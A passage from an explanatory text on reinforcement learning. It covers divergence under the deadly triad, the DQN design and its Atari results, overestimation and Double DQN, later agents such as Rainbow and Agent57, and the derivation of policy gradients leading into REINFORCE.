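After ten updates w is about 2.2, and after a hundred it is about 2,200. Each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, so the gap between them grows. A smaller step size would only slow the growth, because each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is above 1 for any positive α when γ is above 0.5.

Now let the agent train on the second state as well. Its target is 0 and its estimate is 2w, so the error is −2w. The derivative of 2w with respect to w is 2, which gives

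w ← w + 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = 0.6w

One update from each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648. After ten such pairs of updates, w has fallen from 1 to about 0.013. Whether w shrinks or grows depends on the ratio of the two kinds of update. It still shrinks with six updates from the first state for every one from the second, but it grows with seven.

An agent that learns about the policy it is following cannot get the balance wrong here, because every visit to the first state leads to a visit to the second. Learning from off-policy data removes this guarantee. Suppose the agent is estimating the value of a policy that ends the episode in the second state, but the policy that gathers the data always takes a different action there. The data then contain many examples of the first transition and none of the ending.

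### The three ingredients

Divergence of this kind needs three ingredients together, and removing any one of them from the example stops it:

- Function approximation means computing the values from shared parameters. With a table, the first value would rise from 1 to 1.8 and stop there, because the updates would leave the second value at 2.
- Bootstrapping makes the target depend on w. With the full return as the target, which is 0, every update from the first state would multiply w by 0.9.
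- Off-policy data can contain the first transition without the second. With on-policy data, the two updates alternate and w shrinks.

Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. Q-learning with a neural network contains all three.

Leemon Baird published a complete example in 1995, and Rawat describes a six-state version of it. Five states lead to the sixth, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. Each state's estimated value is the sum of its own term and a term that depends on a weight shared by all six. Training uses all six transitions equally often. If the sixth state's estimate starts high enough, each of the other five pushes the shared weight up, and only the sixth pushes it down. The weight grows without limit, although a table would learn the correct values of 0. An agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in the sixth state, so the downward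 push would dominate.

Rawat distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and does badly on new cases. More data helps against overfitting, but an agent that collects more transitions in the same proportions will still diverge.

In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning from on-policy data converges if the values are linear in the parameters, as w and 2w are. The resulting error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the parameters allow, or ten times when γ = 0.9. They also showed that estimates can diverge with nonlinear functions, the class that includes neural networks. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most research kept to linear functions for some time afterwards.

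The one great success with a neural network had been the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned on-policy by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat it in chess, Go and checkers went less well. According to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice help the program explore and make the values change smoothly from one position to the next.

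### The deep Q-network

The deep Q-network, or DQN, combines Q-learning with a many-layered network. Mnih and colleagues introduced it in 2013 for Atari video games. In 2015 they enlarged the network and added a second one to compute the targets. They used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each.

An Atari frame is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. The program first takes the brighter value of each pixel from two consecutive frames, because the console could draw only a few objects at once and some appear only in every other frame. It then shrinks the image to 84 × 84 pixels and converts it to grey. The network's input is a stack of the four most recent images, since a single image doesn't show which way objects are moving. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which lets it play roughly four times as many games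 with the same computation.

The first three layers are convolutional, which means they use filters to detect patterns in the image. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, the second has 64 of 4 × 4, and the third has 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 ordinary units follows. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, what it learns about a ball in one corner also applies in another. Sharing weights also reduces the number of parameters. The first layer has about 8,000, but would need about 360 million if each output had its own weight for every pixel.

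The network's last layer has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output is the estimated value of that action. Earlier designs fed the action into the network along with the state, so finding the largest value took a separate calculation for every action. This design computes all the values in a single pass through the network.

At each step, the 2015 algorithm then does the following:

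1. It picks an action by the ε-greedy rule. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.
2. It carries out the action and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
3. It draws 32 transitions at random from the memory.
4. For each of them it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or just r if the episode ended there. θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters, and γ is 0.99.
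5. It takes one gradient step that moves Q(s, a; θ) towards these targets, changing θ but not θ⁻.
6. After every C updates, where C is a number the designer chooses, it copies θ into θ⁻.

### Replay memory, target network and clipping

Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin introduced in the early 1990s, stores transitions in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. Successive screens are nearly identical, so learning from transitions in order pushes the parameters repeatedly in the same direction. Random sampling breaks up these sequences. Storing transitions also means that each can be used in many updates instead of just one.

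Replay also weakens a feedback loop between the agent's behaviour and its training data. Suppose the agent currently estimates that moving left is best. It then trains mostly on data from the left side of the screen. If its estimates change so that moving right looks better, the data suddenly shift to the other side. The replay memory holds experience from many past versions of the policy, so its contents change slowly.

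However, replay requires off-policy learning, because old transitions come from policies that the agent no longer follows. Mnih and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing Q-learning. Replay therefore reduces one source of instability but depends on off-policy learning, one of the three ingredients of divergence. Mnih and colleagues also mention that sampling uniformly from the memory gives rare, informative transitions no more weight than routine ones.

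The target network, with parameters θ⁻, addresses the moving target. In a game, s and s′ look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for s usually also raises the estimates for s′, and therefore the target. Freezing the target's parameters for C updates delays this effect. Between copies, training the main network is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out. An older method, neural fitted Q-iteration, had a similar effect but retrained a network from scratch hundreds of times, which was too slow for large networks.

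One game may award a single point for a success and another hundreds, so a learning rate that suits one would be wrong for the other. DQN therefore clips rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Clipping lets all the games share one learning rate, but it can change the task. In the two-room example, it turns the reward of 5 for "finish" into 1. "Go" is then worth only 0.9, less than the 1 for "take", so an agent that learned perfectly would choose the worse action.

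DQN also limits the temporal-difference error in each update to between −1 and 1. If the estimate is 2 and the target is 5, the update uses an error of 1 instead of 3. This limits how far one surprising transition can move the parameters. For large errors, limiting the error amounts to minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error.

Performance dropped when Mnih and colleagues disabled replay or the target network, but there is no proof that either one makes the estimates converge.

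### What a target network cannot fix

The example with values w and 2w shows why. Let w⁻ be the frozen copy, and suppose the agent again trains only on the first transition. The target stays at 0.9 × 2w⁻ = 1.8w⁻, and w moves towards it. At the next copy, w⁻ takes the larger value of w, so the target rises again. If the agent copies after every ten updates, w grows by a factor of 1.52 over those ten updates, compared with 2.16 without a target network. If it copies after every thousand, w grows by a factor of 1.8 per thousand updates. The growth is much slower, but no copying interval stops it. Replay would not help either, because the memory would contain only the first transition.

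If the data include both states equally often, the target network works well. The w that best fits targets of 1.8w⁻ and 0 is 0.36w⁻, so w shrinks at every copy.

Balanced data are not always enough, though. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example in which the second state leads back to itself instead of ending the episode, with γ = 0.99. If the two states have values w and 2w, both targets are 1.98w⁻, and the best fit to them is w ≈ 1.19w⁻. The parameter therefore grows by about 19% each time it is copied to w⁻, even though the agent sees both states equally often and fits the targets as well as the formula allows.

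In both versions the formula can represent the true values, by setting w to 0, but it can't represent the targets used during training. In the original example, the targets for a given w⁻ are 1.8w⁻ and 0, and no w produces that pair. Rawat makes the general point that a guarantee for value-based methods requires more than a set of functions that contains the right answer. It is sufficient if, in addition, applying the Bellman equation to any function in the set gives another function in the set. A table always meets this condition because it can store any values.

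### Recent results on stability

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a target network guarantees convergence with nonlinear functions and off-policy data, given some regularity conditions and a well-chosen copying interval. The w and 2w example with only the first transition must violate those conditions, since no copying interval makes it converge.

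*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a test for linear functions. If the errors are certain to shrink when the frozen targets are fitted perfectly before each copy, and the step size is small enough, every sufficiently long copying interval leads to convergence. In the examples above, the factor of 0.36 passes this test, while 1.8 and 1.19 fail. Intermediate intervals need a separate check, because convergence at very short and very long intervals does not guarantee convergence between them.

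Other work changes how the agent gathers its data. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, studied Q-learning with linear functions and no target network, replay or other modification. Their agent usually favours actions with higher estimates, but the probabilities change smoothly with the estimates, and a small share of its actions are completely random. Once the parameters are large, scaling them all up by the same factor does not change these probabilities. Under this rule, the average squared size of the parameters stays bounded.

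The guarantee is weaker than the one for a table. The parameters end up within a bounded region, but they may not settle on a particular value, let alone the right one. Like Nanda and Chen's analysis of tables, the result does not cover the ε-greedy rule, which DQN uses. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that some other smooth rules would also work if scaled in the same way.

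The copying interval also affects how quickly the agent learns. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) treats each interval as one approximate round of dynamic programming. Early on, the estimates are so far off that even a rough round improves them, so short intervals are efficient. Near the solution, a rough round can make the estimates worse. The paper proves that, for tables, the interval should grow by a constant factor from one copy to the next, about 7% each time with γ = 0.9. In experiments with DQN on a simulated lunar lander, the agent sometimes failed completely with short fixed intervals, learned quickly but then stopped improving with medium ones, and learned slowly but successfully with long ones.

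Another approach is to pull the parameters towards a fixed value. In the w and 2w example, subtracting 0.1w at every update changes the multiplier from 1.08 to 0.98, so w shrinks even when the agent sees only the first transition. This pull can bias the estimate, because it would leave w too close to 0 if the correct value were not 0.

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved a result of this kind for two-layer neural networks. Their method adds random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights. If the target were fixed, the noise and penalty would draw the network towards a single best solution at a certain rate. Learning converges if that rate exceeds a measure of how strongly changes in the target affect the problem the network is solving. The noise and penalty also move the solution away from the true values, and the bound on this error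 grows as γ approaches 1. The same argument covers a version of Q-learning with off-policy data.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and updates that use exact averages over the data instead of samples. DQN has a finite network with more layers, trains on 32 sampled transitions at a time, and uses neither the added noise nor the penalty, so its stability on a new task still has to be tested by experiment.

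## Deep Q-networks on Atari: results and overestimated values

Researchers have mostly tested deep Q-networks on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The Arcade Learning Environment software runs dozens of these games on a modern computer, and the agent's reward is the change in the game score. Commercial designers wrote the games for human players, so researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their algorithms.

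### Seven games in 2013

In their first study, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for 10 million frames each. They compared it with two earlier methods that used SARSA and hand-designed Atari features. Those features represented each of the console's 128 colours separately. In many games each type of object has its own colour, so this came close to giving the agent the objects' locations. DQN had to learn to detect objects from the images.

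| Game | Random play | Better of the two earlier methods | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The human figures are an expert player's median scores after about two hours on each game. DQN beat the expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but on Seaquest the expert scored 16 times as much. Mnih and colleagues say DQN did poorly on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders because these games require long-term strategies.

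The settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders. The agent acted on every fourth frame in the other games, but the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible to it at that rate, so there it acted on every third frame.

### Forty-nine games in 2015

The 2015 study covered 49 games. Training on each game lasted 50 million frames, counting only those on which the agent chose an action. This equals 38 days of play, or about 200 million frames of the game itself at 60 frames per second. Later studies use the 200 million figure.

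Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five of the games and then kept them fixed for the rest. To compare games with very different scoring, they put each result on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0% and the human 100%. The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played about twenty rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound.

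DQN did better than the earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It scored above 75%, which Mnih and colleagues counted as human level, on 29 of the 49. Its scores varied widely. DQN scored 1,327% on Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, but only 26% on Seaquest, 13% on Ms. Pac-Man and less than 3% on Private Eye, a detective game.

The best Breakout strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it and destroy many bricks. DQN learned this strategy, and its value estimates rose before the ball broke through. The estimated state value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and over 23 afterwards. In Pong, the estimates for all actions were about 0.7 while the ball was far from the agent's paddle. As the ball came closer, the estimate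 for "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have missed the ball.

### Removing replay and the target network

To find out how much the replay memory and the target network contributed, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five games with each of them switched on or off. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, reproduces the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
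|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without experience replay or a target network, the network learned almost nothing on Breakout and River Raid, where random play scores about 2 and 1,339. Replay raised scores more than the target network did in every game except Seaquest. Using both gave the highest scores in all five games.

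These agents trained for only 10 million frames. Mnih and colleagues tested each one every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score, so the table shows each version's best performance but not whether it later got worse.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. The human tester averaged 4,367 points and DQN scored 0.

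The difficulty is exploration. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. Even if half the available actions were acceptable at every decision, random play would reach the key only about once in 10²¹ attempts. An agent that makes 50 million decisions can make fewer than a million attempts.

Until the agent reaches the key, all its rewards are 0. Estimates of 0 for every action then fit the data perfectly, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A larger network or a more stable update would not help, and neither would the replay memory, which contains only events that have already happened. In the two rooms, one random "go" was enough to reach the room with the 5, but here the ε-greedy rule would have to produce a long sequence of suitable actions by luck.

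*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this problem from delayed reward. In the game Skiing, the agent always gets a reward, but only at the end of each downhill run. The reward depends on the total time, which includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalties.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

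DQN also tends to overestimate how much its actions are worth. The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is +1. Its average is therefore ¾ − ¼ = ½, although each estimate is correct on average.

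More actions make the bias larger. With ten actions all truly worth 0, and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. For errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, there is a simple formula, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove. With m equally good actions, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

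(m − 1) / (m + 1)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" shows that if all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of ⅓ with two actions and about 0.82 with ten. It also shows that errors from any source can cause overestimation, whether they come from random rewards or from a network that fits some states badly in a game with no randomness.

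Such a bias can change which action looks best. If room B now contains ten doors, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, going to B is worth 0, while "take" is still worth 1. If the agent tries each door once and uses the reward as its estimate, the highest estimate in B is about 1.54 on average. The average target for "go" is then 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, which is more than the agent would get from "take". With a table, further tries would average out the noise, but a network's errors can persist.

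Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states, where taking the maximum again can increase it. Take an endless task in which every reward is 0 and every state has ten actions. If new errors with a standard deviation of 1 kept appearing in the estimates, the average bias b would settle where b = γ(b + 1.54). With γ = 0.99, the average estimate would be about 152, although the true value of every action is 0.

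Overestimation is harmless if it raises all the values equally, because the best action still ranks first. It can even help by making untried actions attractive, as high initial estimates do. But the errors caused by taking the maximum are uneven and appear after the agent has updated its estimates, so they do not reliably lead it to try actions it knows little about.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents obtained. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, to varying degrees. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had used the average estimate to track progress because it rose much more smoothly than the score. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as the estimates grew enormously.

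### Separating choice from evaluation

Taking the maximum uses the same estimates both to choose an action and to value it. An action may have the highest estimate partly because its error is large and positive, and that error then goes into the target.

Suppose the agent instead has two independent sets of estimates for the ten doors. It chooses the door with the highest estimate in the first set, but takes that door's value from the second. Only errors in the first set affect the choice, so the chosen door's error in the second set is as likely to be negative as positive. The value therefore averages 0, which is correct.

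Hado van Hasselt introduced Double Q-learning, which works this way, in 2010. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and after each step picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q₁, the update is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γQ₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

where a\* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to Q₁. If it picks Q₂, the tables swap roles. The method converges to the correct values under the same conditions as Q-learning.

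Before it converges, double Q-learning can underestimate values. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and errors in Q₁ lead to the wrong choice a quarter of the time. The value from Q₂ then averages ¾, although the best action is worth 1.

### Double DQN

DQN already has two sets of parameters, the current θ and the older copy θ⁻ in its target network. Double DQN uses θ to choose the next action and θ⁻ to evaluate it:

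target = r + γQ(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

The original DQN used θ⁻ for both. Nothing else in the algorithm changes, and no additional network is necessary.

With the settings that Mnih and colleagues had chosen for DQN, the change raised the median normalised score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. Results for individual games varied:

| Game | Human | DQN | Double DQN |
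|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 18,257 | 48,377 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 5,286 | 7,995 |
| Breakout | 32 | 401 | 375 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 8,309 | 4,139 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 0 | 0 |

The games were deterministic, so an agent that always began at the same point might have memorised a sequence of actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore also started the agents from 100 positions per game that a human expert had reached, and let them play for up to 30 minutes. The median score fell to 47.5% for DQN and 88.4% for Double DQN. Double DQN reached 116.7% when it was set to explore less and to copy θ into θ⁻ every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000.

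The longer interval between copies helps because the two sets of parameters are identical right after each copy, which makes the target the same as in ordinary Q-learning. Between copies, θ⁻ is still just an older version of θ, so their errors tend to be similar. Double DQN therefore removes only part of the bias.

### Training two sets of values

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) came closer to the original method by training two sets of action values. The sets share most of one network but have separate output layers, and each is trained on its own random samples from the replay memory. The target for each set uses the next action with the highest value in that set, but takes that action's value from the other set. Both steps use frozen copies, so the targets stay fixed until the copies are updated.

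The new method was compared with Double DQN on 57 games, with five runs on each. Double DQN overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new method reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher in 47. With the top and bottom quarters of the results left out, its average normalised score was 31% higher.

Further separation brought no further gains. With two entirely separate networks, the agents often underestimated values, and their advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. Giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates even more and made the scores much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation does not necessarily mean better play. Sharing layers and data leaves some bias but also helps the network learn.

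### Later agents

Double DQN was one of several changes to DQN that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as targeted repairs. The others change how the agent samples data, explores and represents values:

- Prioritised replay samples surprising transitions, those with large temporal-difference errors, more often than routine ones.
- Multi-step targets add up several real rewards before using an estimate, so news of a reward reaches earlier states sooner.
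- Dueling networks estimate the value of the state separately from how much better or worse each action is.
- Noisy networks explore by adding random noise to the weights, in place of the ε-greedy rule.
- Distributional methods predict the whole range of possible returns and their probabilities, where DQN predicts only the average.

The Rainbow agent combined all of these changes with Double DQN. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the combination substantially outperforms each change alone and has become a standard reference for value-based methods.

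By the start of 2020, the best agents beat the human score on 51 or 52 of 57 games but often learned nothing on the others. Agent57, from Badia and colleagues, was the first to beat it on all 57.

To deal with rare rewards, Agent57 learns from the game's reward plus β times a bonus for novelty. One part of the bonus is for screens unlike those seen earlier in the current episode, and it fades quickly as the episode goes on. The other part is for screens unlike those seen over the whole of training, and it fades slowly. Agent57 trains 32 policies with different values of β and γ, and a separate controller chooses among them based on their recent scores.

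The discount factors (γ) go up to 0.9999, which helps with delayed rewards. A penalty 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.004% of its size with γ = 0.99 and about 90% with γ = 0.9999.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to beat the human score in every game. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. One obstacle was that a target network delays the effect of improved estimates on the targets, so their agent, MEME, computes targets with the current network. It skips an update if the current network's estimate is already far from the target network's and the update would push it further away.

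An agent can pass the human score without mastering the game. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may underestimate what people can do, and the tester had practised for only about two hours. MEME's 75 days are still about 900 times as long. Another benchmark, Atari 100k, allows an agent 400,000 frames, slightly less than two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues object that allowing so few frames encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy.

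### Value-based learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build new agents with components of DQN. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of exploration bonuses, uses the Double DQN target in all its Atari agents. The agents use a replay memory of a million transitions and a target network updated every 10,000 steps.

Lintunen and Machado combined Rainbow's components with learned skills in an agent called Wayfarer. A skill is a policy that controls the agent for many steps, such as one that goes right and down any ladder. Wayfarer builds a map that places screens near each other if one soon follows the other in play, and it trains each skill by rewarding movement in one direction across the map. A few skills can replace the roughly 70 decisions needed to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

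Wayfarer also avoids clipping rewards. It compresses returns with a function close to √(z + 1) − 1 for a positive return z. In the two rooms, returns of 4.5 for "go" and 1 for "take" become about 1.35 and 0.41, so "go" remains the better choice.

On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer had the best overall results of any agent that learns from a single copy of the game. Its median normalised score was 69% after 200 million frames. No agent in the comparison scored above zero on Pitfall!, a game with long stretches between rewards.

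High scores can also depend on details that would not matter to a person. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, describe Atari as "far from being solved", because agents often fail completely after a small visual change or even when the game becomes easier. They rebuilt more than 45 of the games so that researchers can change the rules and graphics. They tested an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is not a purely value-based method, so this weakness is not specific to Q-learning. Parr notes that DQN can also behave strangely when irrelevant graphics appear on the screen.

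The need for data matters less where simulation is fast. With the rebuilt games, a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Nobody can speed up a physical robot this way, and Kapturowski and colleagues point out that time and cost limit the data for many real tasks.

Results also remain sensitive to settings. Nagarajan and colleagues found that their method did worse when it updated the network twice as often on the same stream of experience. With separate networks and short intervals between copies, its performance could also depend on giving both networks the same initial weights. Checking such choices takes a lot of computing time. Each run took 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics processor, and all their experiments together took an estimated 8 to 13 processor-years.

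In November 2025, Parr judged that DQN still had no guarantee of stability or performance and needed massive amounts of data. By then, PPO was the most popular method in deep reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly and uses value estimates to guide the changes.

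## Improving a policy directly by its gradient

Q-learning and DQN choose actions by ranking their estimated values. A policy gradient method instead stores the policy itself as a formula with adjustable parameters θ. It needs no value estimates to choose an action. If J is the expected return from the start of an episode, the method repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest:

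θ ← θ + α × dJ/dθ

Each parameter has its own update of this form, and α is the step size. The sign is plus because the update is meant to increase the return, whereas training a network on an error decreases the error. According to Sutton and Barto, methods of this kind were among the earliest in reinforcement learning. Value-based methods largely displaced them in the 1990s, before interest in them returned.

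### The softmax policy

The formula has to give probabilities that change smoothly with θ. When there are only a few actions, the usual choice is the softmax policy. Each action a in state s has a preference h(s, a), which can be any number, and

π(a | s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ exp(h(s, b))

where exp(x) means e to the power x and the sum runs over all the actions b. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between preferences matter. With two actions, equal preferences give each a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives the preferred action 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The preferences can be entries in a table or the outputs of a neural network.

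Preferences, unlike estimates of action values, have no correct value to settle at, so they can keep moving apart until the agent almost always picks the better action. If an agent in room A instead put the correct action values of 4.5 and 1 into the softmax formula, it would choose "go" 97% of the time and never improve on that.

### When a direct policy works better

Q-learning has to find the action with the largest value. A motor that accepts any torque has infinitely many possible actions, so the agent can't compare them one by one. A policy can instead output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and draw the torque from it. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes how these two numbers change. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the agent draws a torque of 0.5 that turns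 out better than usual. The mean moves towards 0.5 and the standard deviation shrinks, because the good action was close to the mean. After an equally good result at 2, the mean would move towards 2 and the standard deviation would grow, because the good action was far from the mean, and the agent would then try a wider range of torques.

In some tasks the best policy is random. A poker player who always bluffs with a weak hand, or never does, is easy to beat. Sutton and Barto give an example with no opponent, a corridor of three squares that leads to a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. "Right" and "left" work normally in the first and third squares but are swapped in the second, and the agent cannot tell the squares apart. If it always goes right, it moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. If it always goes left, it never leaves the first. An agent that goes right with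 probability p needs on average

(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

steps to reach the goal. The ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 allows only p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, which take about 44 and 82 steps. The best choice is p ≈ 0.59, which takes about 11.7, and a softmax policy can learn it. Randomness helps only because the squares look alike. An agent that could see which square it was in would reach the goal in three steps.

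A direct policy also changes gradually. With a softmax policy, a small change in θ makes only a small change in the action probabilities and in how often the agent visits each state. By contrast, suppose a Q-learning agent estimates "take" at 1.01 and "go" at 1.00. If one update adds 0.02 to the estimate for "go", the ε-greedy probability of "go" jumps from 5% to 95%. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) describes such jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge when a formula replaces the table. On some simple problems, Q-learning and SARSA never settle on a policy, even when every update fits the formula to the values as well as possible.

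Finally, the policy may be simpler than the values. Peters and Bagnell note in *Policy Gradient Methods* that the best policy often needs far fewer parameters than the corresponding value function, and that designers can easily build their knowledge of a task into the policy's formula. Sutton and Barto cite Tetris as a game in which the policy is easier to represent. In other problems the values are simpler, so value-based methods have this advantage instead.

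Policy gradient methods also have drawbacks. The basic method learns on-policy, so the agent has to collect new episodes after each update, while DQN can reuse a transition many times from its replay memory. Gradient estimates are also noisy, and following the gradient may lead to a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best one overall.

### Deriving the gradient

Write τ for a complete episode, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. As Belomestny and colleagues set out, its probability is a product of terms from the environment and terms from the policy:

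P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The expected return J is the sum of P(τ) × G(τ) over all possible episodes, where G(τ) is the return of episode τ. Changing θ does not change the return of a given episode, only how likely that episode is. The derivative is therefore

dJ/dθ = Σ G(τ) × dP(τ)/dθ

The agent can't calculate this sum directly, because it doesn't know the environment's probabilities and there are usually far too many episodes to list. The log-derivative identity gets around both problems. The derivative of ln x is the derivative of x divided by x, so

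dP(τ)/dθ = P(τ) × d ln P(τ)/dθ

Substituting this into the sum gives

dJ/dθ = Σ P(τ) × G(τ) × d ln P(τ)/dθ

The sum now weights each episode by its probability, so it is an average over the episodes the agent experiences, which it can estimate by playing.

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

ln P(τ) = ln P(s₀) + ln π(a₀ | s₀) + ln P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + ln π(a₁ | s₁) + …

The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are 0. Only the policy's terms remain:

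dJ/dθ = average of [ G(τ) × Σ d ln π(aₜ | sₜ)/dθ ]

where the sum runs over the steps t of the episode. To use this formula, the agent needs the returns it received and the derivatives of its own policy. It never has to know the environment's rules. It never differentiates the reward either, so the reward can come from anything that produces a number, such as a game score or a person's rating.

The agent can reduce the noise in its gradient estimate if it weights each action by the rewards that followed it instead of by the return of the whole episode. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and the terms in the estimate that pair it with those rewards average to zero.

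### The policy gradient theorem

The average return after taking action a in state s is the action value Q(s, a). Using it in place of the sampled returns gives the policy gradient theorem:

dJ/dθ = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) × dπ(a | s)/dθ

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to s in an episode, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. Marbach and Tsitsiklis derived a version for average reward per step in 1998, and Sutton and colleagues extended it to returns from a starting state, with a simpler proof.

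The formula contains no derivative of d(s), even though changing the policy in room A also changes how often the agent reaches room B. The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Changing θ affects both the probabilities and the action values. The rewards and the environment's probabilities stay fixed, so the action values change only through the values of the next states, multiplied by γ. The same reasoning applies to those states and to the ones after them. Each visit to a state adds one term for the change in the action probabilities there, and no other terms remain.

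The two rooms provide a check. Suppose the agent starts in A and tosses a fair coin in each room, with γ = 0.9. Its discounted number of visits is 1.254 for A and 0.564 for B. From the earlier calculation, "go" has an action value of 3.08 and "take" of 1, while "finish" has 5 and "back" has 1.83. When two actions are equally likely, raising one preference by a small amount raises that action's probability by a quarter of the amount and lowers the other's equally. The derivative of the expected return is then

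- 1.254 × ¼ × (3.08 − 1) ≈ 0.65 for the preference for "go"
- 0.564 × ¼ × (5 − 1.83) ≈ 0.45 for the preference for "finish"

Both derivatives are positive, so a gradient step makes both good actions more likely. "Finish" has the larger advantage over its alternative, but its derivative is smaller because the agent visits B less often.

### REINFORCE

The algorithm that Williams introduced, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from complete episodes:

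1. Play an episode with the current policy.
2. For each step t, add up the discounted rewards from that step on to get the return Gₜ.
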